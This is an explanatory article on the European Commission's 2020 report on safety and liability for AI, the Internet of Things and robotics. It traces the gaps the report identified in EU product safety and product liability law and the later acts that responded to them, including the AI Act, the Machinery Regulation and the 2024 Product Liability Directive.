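# The European Commission's 2020 report on safety and liability for AI, the Internet of Things and robotics (COM(2020) 64)

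## What the report is and the two kinds of law it examines

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* is a 17-page policy document about artificial intelligence (AI), robots and the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with a network connection. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, examined whether Europe's rules on product safety and on compensation still worked for these technologies. It published the report on 19 February 2020 as COM(2020) 64 and addressed it to the European Parliament, the Council (where national governments vote on EU laws) and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body.

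The report is not legally binding, so it did not require companies to change their products or give victims new claims. The Commission offered its ideas "for discussion" and wrote that it had covered only the key issues identified so far. Since then, the EU has rewritten its product safety rules and adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

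On the same day as the report, the Commission published a broader policy paper, its White Paper on AI, COM(2020) 65. *Consultation on The White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, by Godinho, Flores and Marques, describes its two halves as an "ecosystem of excellence", made up of measures for research, skills and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", made up of rules. For high-risk AI, those rules would cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. They were the forerunner of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The report examined in more detail how the law deals with AI products that are unsafe or have already hurt someone.

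### Where the report came from

The European Commission promised the report in its April 2018 Communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which noted that advanced robots and connected products might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they were first put into operation. The report, on gaps in the safety and liability rules, was due by mid-2019 but came out more than half a year late. The Commission had also promised guidance by mid-2019 on how to interpret the 1985 Directive, the EU's law on producers' liability for defective products.

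By then the Commission had evaluated the two laws on which the report builds most directly, the 1985 Directive and the 2006 Machinery Directive, which sets health and safety requirements for machines, including robots. It published both evaluations on 7 May 2018 and, as EUbusiness reported at the time, judged both laws fit for purpose. The Commission also drew on its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which had reported in November 2019.

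In *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), the European Commission evaluated the 1985 Directive and described it as still "an adequate tool", but wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "product", "defect" and "damage". The outside study behind the evaluation found 798 product liability claims from 2000 to 2016. Only one court case specifically concerned emerging digital technology, a data storage unit in Bulgaria. The Commission wrote that it could reach no definitive conclusion on new technologies.

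The 2020 report is largely a forecast. The Commission had no body of court cases to draw on, so it reasoned from how AI works to the trouble that victims would probably have in court. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposed AI Liability Directive, acknowledged that there were still no court cases showing the problem and that most AI systems of the kind likely to cause it had not reached the market. Some participants in the Commission's 2020 webinars had argued that new measures should respond to demonstrated problems. The Commission replied that companies need legal certainty, and the public needs some trust, before such systems go on sale.

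### Safety law before the accident, liability law after it

Product safety law and civil liability share a goal but work at different times. Product safety law applies before a product reaches the market and while it is on sale. The manufacturer must assess the product's risks, design it to meet the legal requirements and supply instructions and warnings. Public authorities check products on the market and can act against dangerous ones. In 2020 most of these duties came from EU laws on particular kinds of product, such as machinery, radio equipment or medical devices. The General Product Safety Directive required all consumer products to be safe, including those that no product-specific law covered. A producer who learned of a danger after the sale had to tell the authorities and deal with it.

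If an accident happens despite safety rules, civil liability law determines who must pay the injured person. According to the European Commission, it both compensates victims and gives those who would have to pay a financial reason to prevent harm.

The concept of a defect links the two bodies of law. Under the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and mandatory safety rules help determine what that is. A product that breaks those rules counts as defective even if the producer took every care. A gap in safety law can therefore create a gap in liability. For instance, if no safety rule requires protection against hackers, the victim of a hacked product will find it harder to prove that it was defective. The Commission conceded that it was unclear how much of such protection people are entitled to expect.

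The two kinds of law also differ in who makes them. Product safety law is mostly EU law, which the EU can amend directly. The 1985 Directive covers only part of liability law, and the rest is left to the member states' civil laws, which differ.

### Three routes to compensation

A person injured by a product or service may have up to three kinds of claim, against different people and under different conditions. The table is based on the Commission's 2020 report and its 2022 impact assessment.

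| Route | Who is liable | What the victim must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National fault-based liability | Anyone whose wrongful conduct caused the harm, such as a driver, a service provider or a producer | Damage, fault, and a causal link between them |
| National strict liability | The owner or operator of something the law treats as a special risk, such as a car, an aircraft or a nuclear plant | Damage, and that the risk materialised (for example, that the car was involved in the accident) |
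| Producers' liability under the 1985 Directive | The manufacturer or importer and, in some cases, the supplier | Damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them |

Fault-based liability is often the hardest of the three to prove, but it covers the most claimants and kinds of harm. According to the European Commission's 2022 assessment, businesses and public bodies can use it as well as private people, and depending on national law it can cover lost profit, lost data or discrimination. The 1985 Directive protects only natural persons, and only against death, injury and damage to private property worth more than 500 euros. Strict liability is the easiest to prove, but it exists only where a national legislature has created it. As an exception to the general rules, courts in a few member states presume fault once the victim has proved the damage and the causal link.

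The European Commission used a car accident to show how one injury can give rise to several claims. A pedestrian injured by a car typically has a strict liability claim against its owner, who in most member states is the person in whose name the car is registered. This claim applies whether or not anyone drove badly. If the driver did drive badly, the pedestrian also has a fault-based claim against the driver. If the brakes failed because of a defect, the pedestrian can also claim against the producer under the 1985 Directive.

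In practice, the pedestrian first claims from the owner's insurer, which pays for the injury because EU law requires insurance for the use of every motor vehicle. If a defect caused the accident, the insurer can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer. The 1985 Directive does not require producers to insure themselves.

If software is driving the car, the pedestrian's claim against the driver weakens first, since there may be no human conduct to blame. The claim against the owner remains, and so does the insurance, because EU motor insurance law treats autonomous vehicles like any others. The pedestrian is still compensated, and the difficult task of finding out what went wrong inside the car falls mainly to an insurer, which can probably better afford it.

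People injured by cars are in a better position than those injured by most other products, though. Most products are not covered by compulsory insurance, and whether strict liability applies to a product such as a delivery robot depends on the country. Where it does not, the injured person has to prove either someone's fault or a defect, and proving either may require explaining how the robot's software behaved.

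### Why AI makes these laws harder to apply

The Commission named several features that AI, connected devices and robots tend to share, and traced most of the legal difficulties back to them:

- **Connectivity.** Outsiders can break into a networked product, and a lost connection can disable a function that keeps people safe.
- **Autonomy.** The product performs tasks with little or no human control, so its behaviour may depart from what the producer assessed before the sale.
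- **Data dependency.** The product makes the decisions its producer intended only if its data are accurate and relevant.
- **Opacity.** People may be unable to reconstruct how the system reached a decision, which is often called the "black box" effect.
- **Complexity.** Many components and many companies contribute to one product, and a victim may not be able to tell which of them caused the damage.
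- **Openness to updates.** Software changes after the sale, so the product that does the harm may differ from the one the producer tested.

Few of these features were new in 2020. The Commission pointed out that computers and transport systems already had complicated supply chains. It also played down autonomy in a footnote, saying that "self-learning" at that time mostly meant learning during training, and that AI machines normally stopped learning before anyone used them, especially in healthcare. The Commission was concerned about what happens when the features occur together. A victim might have to find the responsible company among many, pay an expert to study an algorithm, and get the necessary data from the company that would have to pay if the claim succeeded.

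The Commission found a number of gaps in safety law that "need to be addressed", and it named the General Product Safety Directive, the Machinery Directive and the Radio Equipment Directive among the laws concerned.

The Commission was much more cautious about liability than about safety. It wrote that existing EU and national laws could in principle cope with the new technologies, but that the size and combined effect of the challenges could make it harder to compensate victims in every case where compensation would be justified. It said that adjustments to the 1985 Product Liability Directive and to national liability rules "could be considered". It wanted any changes to be targeted and based on risk, so that harmless applications would not face the same rules as dangerous ones. Its standard was that people injured by AI should be no worse off than people injured by older technologies.

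The Commission also had economic reasons. If nobody knows how courts will apply fault to an AI system, companies and insurers cannot price the risk, and the Commission thought this would particularly affect small firms. If each member state then passed its own law to solve the problem, companies selling across borders would face different rules in different countries.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) were less reassured by the existing law than the Commission was. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission, reviewed the research on AI's safety risks and found evidence that inadequate civil liability rules were making those risks worse. The two positions overlap, since the Commission had also accepted that some victims might go without compensation, but it considered the law basically sound with exceptions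 rather than inadequate for AI.

### The 2020 public consultation

The Commission invited comments on the White Paper and the report from 19 February to 14 June 2020. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, reports more than 1,250 contributions from around the world. Renda and colleagues reviewed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 separate position papers from the consultation.

According to Wahl, 60.7% of respondents wanted to revise the 1985 Directive to cover the risks of certain AI applications, and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI applications. The European Commission later put support for adapting national rules at 63%, but that figure includes people who wanted changes only for specific applications. They would make up roughly 16% of respondents.

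Respondents agreed less about rules that apply before harm occurs. About 42.5% wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk AI, while 30.6% doubted this was wise. About 90% feared that AI could violate fundamental rights.

Citizens were more likely than companies to want some adaptation of national liability rules (72% against 45%). Small and medium-sized firms were more supportive than companies overall, at 60%. One likely reason is that a small firm can be the victim as well as the defendant. A business organisation made this point in the webinars and asked for a lighter burden of proof for companies that suffer harm. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages are a poor guide to public opinion and more useful for showing where the interest groups stood.

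The twelve webinars, held between 8 and 12 June 2020, had 170 participants. Consumer representatives wanted victims to have to prove only their damage, and defendants to disprove the rest. But several technology companies saw no reason to depart from the ordinary rules and wanted claimants to produce some initial evidence of wrongdoing. On strict liability for high-risk AI, most speakers agreed in principle that the person in control of the system should pay. An organisation representing start-ups warned that strict liability could stifle innovation.

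Some written replies went well beyond what the Commission had suggested. Godinho and colleagues, writing for the law faculty of Lusófona University of Porto, asked for a legal presumption of fault against AI developers, so that victims would not have to prove it. They also wanted a European research centre to test algorithms before use, and a favourable result to be required before any new AI system could be approved.

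## Product safety: the gaps the report found and the laws that followed

In 2020, EU product safety law already applied to AI products, though it seldom mentioned them. Legislators had written much of it before such products existed and had kept it technology-neutral, so the general safety requirements for machines also covered robots. The European Commission considered whether these general rules were enough for each feature of AI. Where it had doubts, it usually suggested adding an explicit provision on a risk that the law arguably already covered.

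Five later acts contain most of what came of these suggestions:

- Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30, which the Commission adopted under the Radio Equipment Directive, sets security requirements for connected radio devices.
- The General Product Safety Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), replaced the General Product Safety Directive. It covers consumer products, but only for risks that no more specific EU law deals with.
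- The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027.
- The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for connected hardware and software.
- The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include the AI safety components of certain products. Legislators amended it in July 2026 through the "AI omnibus", the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

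The Machinery Regulation has the clearest link to the 2020 report, which its preamble cites as a reason to cover risks from new digital technologies. For the other acts, the main evidence of a link is that their provisions match what the Commission had suggested.

### Connectivity

The European Commission took two of its examples from the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. Iceland had reported a children's smartwatch. It could not injure the wearer, but its security was so weak that a stranger could use it to track or contact the child. Germany had reported a passenger car whose radio had software gaps that might let an outsider reach the car's control systems and cause an accident. In a third example, which involved no attacker, a connected fire alarm might fail to warn anyone of a fire if it lost its connection.

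The Commission thought the legal concept of safety was wide enough to include such risks, and the two alerts support this view, since both countries had used the existing alert system. Manufacturers mostly lacked security rules to follow when designing products. Only a few laws, such as those on medical devices, radio equipment and vehicles, had any provisions on security, and the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme was voluntary.

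Legislators took up this suggestion more fully than any other. Article 6 of the General Product Safety Regulation requires a safety assessment to consider, where the nature of the product calls for it, protection against malicious outsiders and the possible loss of a connection. This covers both the watch and the fire alarm, to the extent that no more specific law does. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. It also requires that a lost network connection not create a hazard or keep a machine from stopping.

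Since 1 August 2025, Delegated Regulation 2022/30 has required certain connected devices to protect networks, personal data or users' money. Its data protection requirement extends to wearables and childcare devices, so the Icelandic watch would have to meet it, though more to protect privacy than to prevent injury. The Cyber Resilience Act will add security duties for a much wider range of products from December 2027. The German car radio is a different case because cars have their own approval rules and the Machinery Regulation excludes them.

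### Autonomy and human oversight

In 2020, manufacturers already had to assess the risks of a product's use over its whole lifetime before selling it. The European Commission was concerned about products that change their own behaviour until this assessment no longer describes them. It suggested a second assessment when a product changed in an important way that the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by taking on a different function. It cited railway rules, which require anyone planning a significant change to get a safety report from an independent body.

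The Commission's footnote playing down self-learning weakens this argument. In that footnote, attached to the sentence about products that modify their own intended use, the Commission accepted that autonomy did not yet mean performing tasks the developers had not foreseen. If so, hardly any product in 2020 would have needed the second assessment. A system that has stopped learning can still behave in ways its manufacturer did not expect, for instance in poor light, but then the first assessment was inadequate and more testing before the sale is the better remedy. A software update does change such a product, and the law can hold whoever issued the update responsible.

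So the problem was largely one for the future. By 2023 the European Union described it as current. In the preamble to the Machinery Regulation, it wrote that machines recently brought to market could learn new actions, but it gave no examples.

For machinery, legislators mainly chose to restrict learning in advance. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must include in their first risk assessment the hazards they can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must keep an autonomous machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also block any change to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning.

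An independent body must check machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" if they perform safety functions. The law's preamble excludes software that cannot learn or evolve. It is unclear whether the check covers a system that engineers trained by machine learning and then froze. If it does not, and most systems in machines are still frozen, the check will apply to few of them.

The AI Act comes closer to the second assessment. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that it meets the rules) after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

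The European Commission also found that product safety law did not explicitly require human oversight of self-learning products, and suggested adding a requirement that would apply from design through the product's life. Article 14 of the AI Act contains such a requirement for high-risk systems, though the omnibus changed how it takes effect for machinery.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices. They apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only through each sector's own rules. In 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by legislators. Those requirements must apply by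 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

How much human oversight a factory robot needs will therefore depend on the rules the Commission writes. Until it writes them, a narrower rule in the Machinery Regulation requires that an autonomous machine can be corrected at all times so that it stays safe.

### Mental health

EU law defined a safe product by its risks to people's safety and health. The European Commission took health to include mental health, as the World Health Organization does, but observed that people generally used "safety" to mean protection from physical harm. It was concerned that living or working with humanoid robots could cause lasting stress, especially for older people in care. Research it cited linked older people's sense of safety to secure relationships with care staff, control over their daily routines and being told about them.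 The Commission wanted the law to cover mental health explicitly. It also suggested that makers of humanoid robots, among others, could be required to consider the immaterial harm their products might do to users.

EU consumer law now partly addresses the risk that connected products pose to mental health. Under recital 23 of the General Product Safety Regulation, safety assessments should take account of this risk, particularly for children. But recitals only guide how courts and authorities interpret a law, and the binding list of factors in Article 6 does not include mental health.

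The Machinery Regulation's binding rules require manufacturers to minimise operators' psychological stress, as the 2006 Directive did. Where relevant, autonomous machines must now also respond to people appropriately and make clear what they are about to do and why. However, an "operator" is someone who runs, installs, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, which probably excludes a care-home resident whom a robot lifts out of bed. Another clause, on stress from interacting with machinery, is not limited to operators, but it is in a section on the risks of moving parts. None of the five acts contains the specific duty for makers of humanoid robots.

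### Faulty data

The European Commission used the example of fruit-picking robots to show how faulty data can cause injury. Their algorithms already classified fruit with success rates above 90%, but a flaw in the datasets could still lead a robot to injure a person or an animal. In 2020 producers were supposed to consider the accuracy and relevance of data when they designed and tested a product, but no safety law explicitly covered faulty data. The Commission asked whether the law should require good data at the design stage and ways to keep it good while the product is in use.

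The AI Act regulates the data used both to develop and to operate high-risk systems. Under Article 10, as amended in 2026, the data used to train, validate and test a system must meet quality criteria. Article 26 requires those who use the system to keep its input data relevant and representative, as far as they control that data.

These rules may still not cover the fruit-picking robot. It is a machine, so they can apply to it only through the Commission's delegated act, which will cover only high-risk AI. To be high-risk, the AI must be a product or a safety component of one, and that product must need an independent conformity assessment. The fruit-recognition software could count as a safety component, because that category still includes any AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety.

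The second condition is harder to meet because, among AI systems in machines, the European Union requires an independent check only for learning systems that perform a safety function, meaning one that protects people from a risk. Finding ripe fruit is not such a function. On this reading, the data rules would not cover the Commission's example, and the manufacturer would have only its general duty to assess risks.

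### Opacity

Opacity can also keep authorities from establishing who was responsible for an accident. Product safety law in 2020 did not explicitly address this. The European Commission wanted legislators to consider requirements for transparency, robustness and accountability. It suggested that, after an accident, an algorithm's developers could be required to disclose its design parameters and metadata describing its datasets.

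None of the five acts contains that duty in that form. Legislators instead required companies to keep records in advance and gave authorities access to them. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines with software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. An authority must give reasons for requesting these records, and they serve only to demonstrate that the machine complies with the regulation.

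Article 74 of the AI Act lets authorities obtain the documentation and datasets of high-risk systems when they need them for their work. This goes further than the Commission had suggested, because it includes the data itself and applies even if no accident has happened, but it covers only high-risk AI.

For other consumer products, the nearest equivalent is Article 20 of the General Product Safety Regulation. It requires manufacturers to report accidents that killed someone or seriously harmed their health, and to supply "any other relevant information" on request. An authority might use this to ask for design parameters, though the article does not mention them. Liability law determines whether injured people can use such records in court.

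### Complex systems, software and updates

The European Commission found fewer gaps in the rules on products that work together. A producer who expected a device to interact with others, for instance in a smart home, already had to consider this in the risk assessment. In transport, authorities approved both the components and the whole vehicle or aircraft.

Later laws made these duties more explicit. The General Product Safety Regulation requires safety assessments to consider how other products might affect the one under review, including separate items meant to change or complete how it works, such as an app that controls a heater. The Machinery Regulation extended the risk assessment to interactions between machines that operate as one system.

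In 2020, the European Commission compared ordinary software updates to maintenance. But if an update substantially modified a product, the product might count as new and have to be checked again. The Commission took this view from its own guide to EU product rules.

Both 2023 regulations now define a substantial modification and include digital changes, but they set different thresholds. For example, a company other than the manufacturer might supply an update that makes a robot move faster and so raises the risk of a collision. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, that company counts as a manufacturer if the change was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment. This does not apply to changes that consumers make, or have someone make, for their own use.

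For machinery, the European Union added the condition that the greater risk must call for either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An update could therefore make a machine more dangerous without counting as substantial.

Stand-alone software, such as an app downloaded after a device is sold, was mostly outside sector-specific safety law in 2020, though the medical devices rules covered it. The European Commission suggested explicit requirements, particularly for software with safety functions. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component now includes separately sold software. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers software sold on its own, but only for cybersecurity. The General Product Safety Regulation applies to any "item", which leaves some doubt about whether an app is a product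 in its own right.

The Commission also suggested requiring features that stop people from uploading software that affects safety. The Machinery Regulation comes close to this by requiring that safety-critical software be protected against corruption and that the machine record any interference with it. For radio equipment, the Commission already had the power to require features that keep a device compliant when someone loads new software, but Delegated Regulation 2022/30 does not use that power.

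### Duties along the supply chain

Under the existing principle, the producer who puts the final product on the market is responsible for all of it, including software from other companies. The European Commission considered this adequate for the supply chains of the time, but suggested explicit duties to cooperate for more complex chains. Each participant that affected safety would have to pass the necessary information to the next, and users who modified a product would take responsibility for their changes.

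Under the General Product Safety Regulation, manufacturers must tell others in the supply chain about safety problems. For six years, companies must also be able to identify who supplied them with a product, a part or embedded software. Products covered by the EU's harmonised sector laws, such as radio equipment, are subject to the duties in those laws instead.

The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Article 25, as amended by the European Union's 2026 omnibus, requires a company that supplies an AI model or component to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The omnibus also made breaches of this duty subject to possible fines. Legislators did not apply the suggestion about users to consumers, since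 the General Product Safety Regulation exempts changes that consumers make for themselves.

### What applies in December 2026

Almost seven years after the report, only two of the five acts apply in full. One is the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, according to Compliance & Risks' guide for companies, *EU Product Safety Reform* (2023).

| Act | In force for companies in December 2026 | Still to come |
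| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated Regulation 2022/30 | All of it | Nothing |
| General Product Safety Regulation | All of it | Nothing |
| Machinery Regulation | Almost none of its duties for manufacturers; the 2006 Directive still governs new machines | Main rules from 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 | Main requirements from 11 December 2027 |
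| AI Act | Prohibited practices, general-purpose AI models, transparency | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The two dates in the last row come from the omnibus. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to listed uses of AI, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products a year later. The European Union postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2027 and those for products to August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

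Under the omnibus, duties that already applied remained in force, and the transparency duties generally kept their date of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. Eight have been in effect since February 2025, and the ninth, which covers non-consensual sexual imagery and child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. None of these provisions sets a general requirement that robots or connected devices be physically safe.

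Even in August 2028, the high-risk duties will not apply to every product on sale. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component. Under the omnibus, a manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of such a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for use by public authorities have a final date for compliance, 2 August 2030.

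## Producers' liability for defective products: from the 1985 rules to the 2024 Directive

The 1985 Directive makes producers liable for defective products regardless of fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces it for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The new Directive addresses every doubt about the 1985 Directive that the Commission raised in 2020, usually in the claimant's favour.

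### How a claim works under the 1985 Directive

The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not how the defect arose. If a kettle's handle breaks and boiling water scalds the owner, the owner must show that they were burned, that people are entitled to expect a handle to hold, and that the break caused the burns.

The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small software businesses in Austria, describes the 500-euro threshold for other property damage as a deductible, so the claimant bears the first 500 euros.

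Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. All claims expire ten years after the producer put the product into circulation, even if an illness takes longer to appear.

Producers can avoid liability by proving one of several defences. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation (the later-defect defence). Another is that scientific and technical knowledge at that time could not have revealed the defect (the development-risk defence).

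Under the 1985 Directive, courts therefore judge a product mainly as it was on the day the producer put it into circulation. This works well for a kettle, which leaves the factory finished, but less well for a product that the manufacturer can still change years later.

### Whether software is a product

The 1985 Directive defines a product as any movable item, plus electricity. In 2020, the European Commission thought software controlling a physical product could count as part of it, but that some stand-alone software was harder to classify and might be a service. If someone downloaded an app to control a heater and the app caused a fire, it was unclear whether the developer counted as a producer.

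Article 4 of the 2024 Directive settles this by including software in the definition of a product. According to the preamble, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, count as components if the manufacturer controls them, but internet access does not. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may still be defective, which would cover the Commission's example of a connected fire alarm.

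Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether it covers dangerous advice from a chatbot, because the chatbot is software but the advice is arguably information.

Article 2 of the 2024 Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes code in an open repository is therefore not liable. The exception does not apply if the developer charges for the software or collects users' personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's defective code into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable and the volunteer is not. Januschewsky thinks a free tool on a company's website probably would not qualify for the exception.

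### Products that change after the sale

The European Commission suggested revisiting the concept of "putting into circulation" because products may learn or receive updates afterwards. It also expected producers to use the defence that a defect arose after the product was put into circulation more often.

The 2024 Directive refers instead to "placing on the market" (the first supply of a product in the EU) and "putting into service" (the first commercial use of a product not already placed on the market). The bigger change is the concept of the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, a product remains within that control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through another company. Control also extends to other companies' software if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it.

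Under Article 7, courts assess a product's safety as of the time it left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale. Article 11 keeps the defence that a defect arose later, but removes it for defects that result from software, a related digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if these were within the manufacturer's control. The European Union gives the example of a smart television that its manufacturer presents as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective and causes damage, both companies are liable, even though the defect arose after the sale.

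Article 7 also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The Commission had asked under what conditions self-learning should prolong a producer's liability, and the new rules prolong it for at least as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product. Liability may last longer, because the ability to learn was part of the original design.

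A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the damage relates to a part it did not change. Product safety law determines what counts as substantial, so the different thresholds in the General Product Safety Regulation and the Machinery Regulation also affect liability.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

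The European Commission also expected producers of products that change over time to rely more on the development-risk defence. Article 11 of the 2024 Directive keeps this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance.

If researchers discover a flaw after the sale, while the manufacturer still controls the product and can fix it, the manufacturer may no longer be able to argue that nobody knew about the flaw on the day of the sale. However, Article 11 is loosely worded. It refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of control, and courts will have to decide which applies.

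With AI, much will depend on how a court describes the defect. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered a particular behaviour in advance. The claimant could reply that the defect was the lack of adequate limits on the system's learning, and that this danger was well known.

Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that deny producers this defence, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New laws of this kind must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law continues to exclude it.

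### Hackers and skipped updates

Article 7 now requires courts to consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding how much protection against hackers people are entitled to expect. These will include the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements once they apply. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a hacker exploited the defect.

Under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer whose product becomes unsafe because it failed to supply a necessary security update cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the product was placed on the market. The Directive does not, however, oblige manufacturers to supply updates.

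The Commission feared that victims who had not installed a safety update would receive less compensation. Article 13 of the 2024 Directive allows this. Courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and the preamble gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A person who never learned of the update would presumably not be negligent.

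If the owner of a device skips an update and the device injures a visitor, Article 13 does not reduce the visitor's claim, because the visitor is not at fault. But the manufacturer can argue that it supplied the update and could not make the owner install it. The later-defect defence may then succeed if the device was safe when it reached the market.

### Proving the defect and the causal link

Under the 1985 Directive, national rules of evidence determine whether victims can obtain the algorithm and data from the company they are suing.

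Under Article 9 of the 2024 Directive, claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The defendant may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds, and the court can require it to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting access to documents and hearings. Defendants can also obtain evidence from claimants. National law still determines whether third parties, such as a cloud provider, must disclose evidence.

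Claimants will probably ask for the safety records that autonomous machines must keep under the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers may object that the regulation requires these records only to demonstrate compliance.

Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but it adds rebuttable presumptions:

| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption |
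| --- | --- |
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires |
| A defect | The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes |
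| A defect, a causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult for the claimant, who shows that the defect or the link is likely |

The presumption in the last row is the most important for opaque AI. According to the preamble, claimants must argue, but need not prove, that proof is excessively difficult, and they need not explain how the AI system works. They must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, which is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often require. The directive does not express "likely" as a percentage.

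According to the preamble, a court should also presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that safety rules require.

### A constructed example: the robot lawnmower

The Commission mentioned automatic lawnmowers in 2020 as products that people are entitled to expect to be safe. In a hypothetical case, a robot lawnmower stops when its sensors detect a person. Three years after selling it, the manufacturer sends a faulty update that slows the mower's reactions. A week later, the mower runs over the foot of its owner, who is standing on the lawn, and ruins a pair of boots worth 200 euros.

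If the mower reached the market in June 2026, the 1985 Directive applies. The owner is well within the ten-year limit, and a mower is clearly a product. But the owner will probably need an expert to show that the update caused the problem, and whether the manufacturer must hand over its test results depends on national law. Even if the owner proves this, the manufacturer can argue that the mower was safe when it went into circulation and that the defect arose three years later.

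The owner could reply that the update was a separate product, or that the mower had always been defective because its design let unsafe updates through. Neither argument is certain to succeed. If both fail, the owner has to prove fault under national law. The 1985 Directive does not cover the boots in any case, because they cost less than 500 euros.

If the same mower reaches the market in June 2027, the 2024 Directive applies. The manufacturer supplied the update, so it cannot use the later-defect defence. The owner can request the update's test results, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose them as required. The court might also treat running over a person in plain view as an obvious malfunction. Once the defect is established, the causal link is easy to prove, because a cut foot is a typical result of a mower stopping too late.

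The manufacturer could still try to rebut these presumptions or argue that the owner was partly at fault, for example because the owner ignored a later update that fixed the problem. The development-risk defence looks weak, because ordinary testing would have revealed the slower reactions. If the claim succeeds, the owner also receives compensation for the boots, since the 2024 Directive has no minimum threshold for property damage.

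If the update had come from another company without the manufacturer's consent, the manufacturer could use the later-defect defence, and the owner would have to claim from that company instead.

### Start date and national laws

The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December" but kept the 1985 Directive only for products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product that reached the market on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May 2026, closed this gap.

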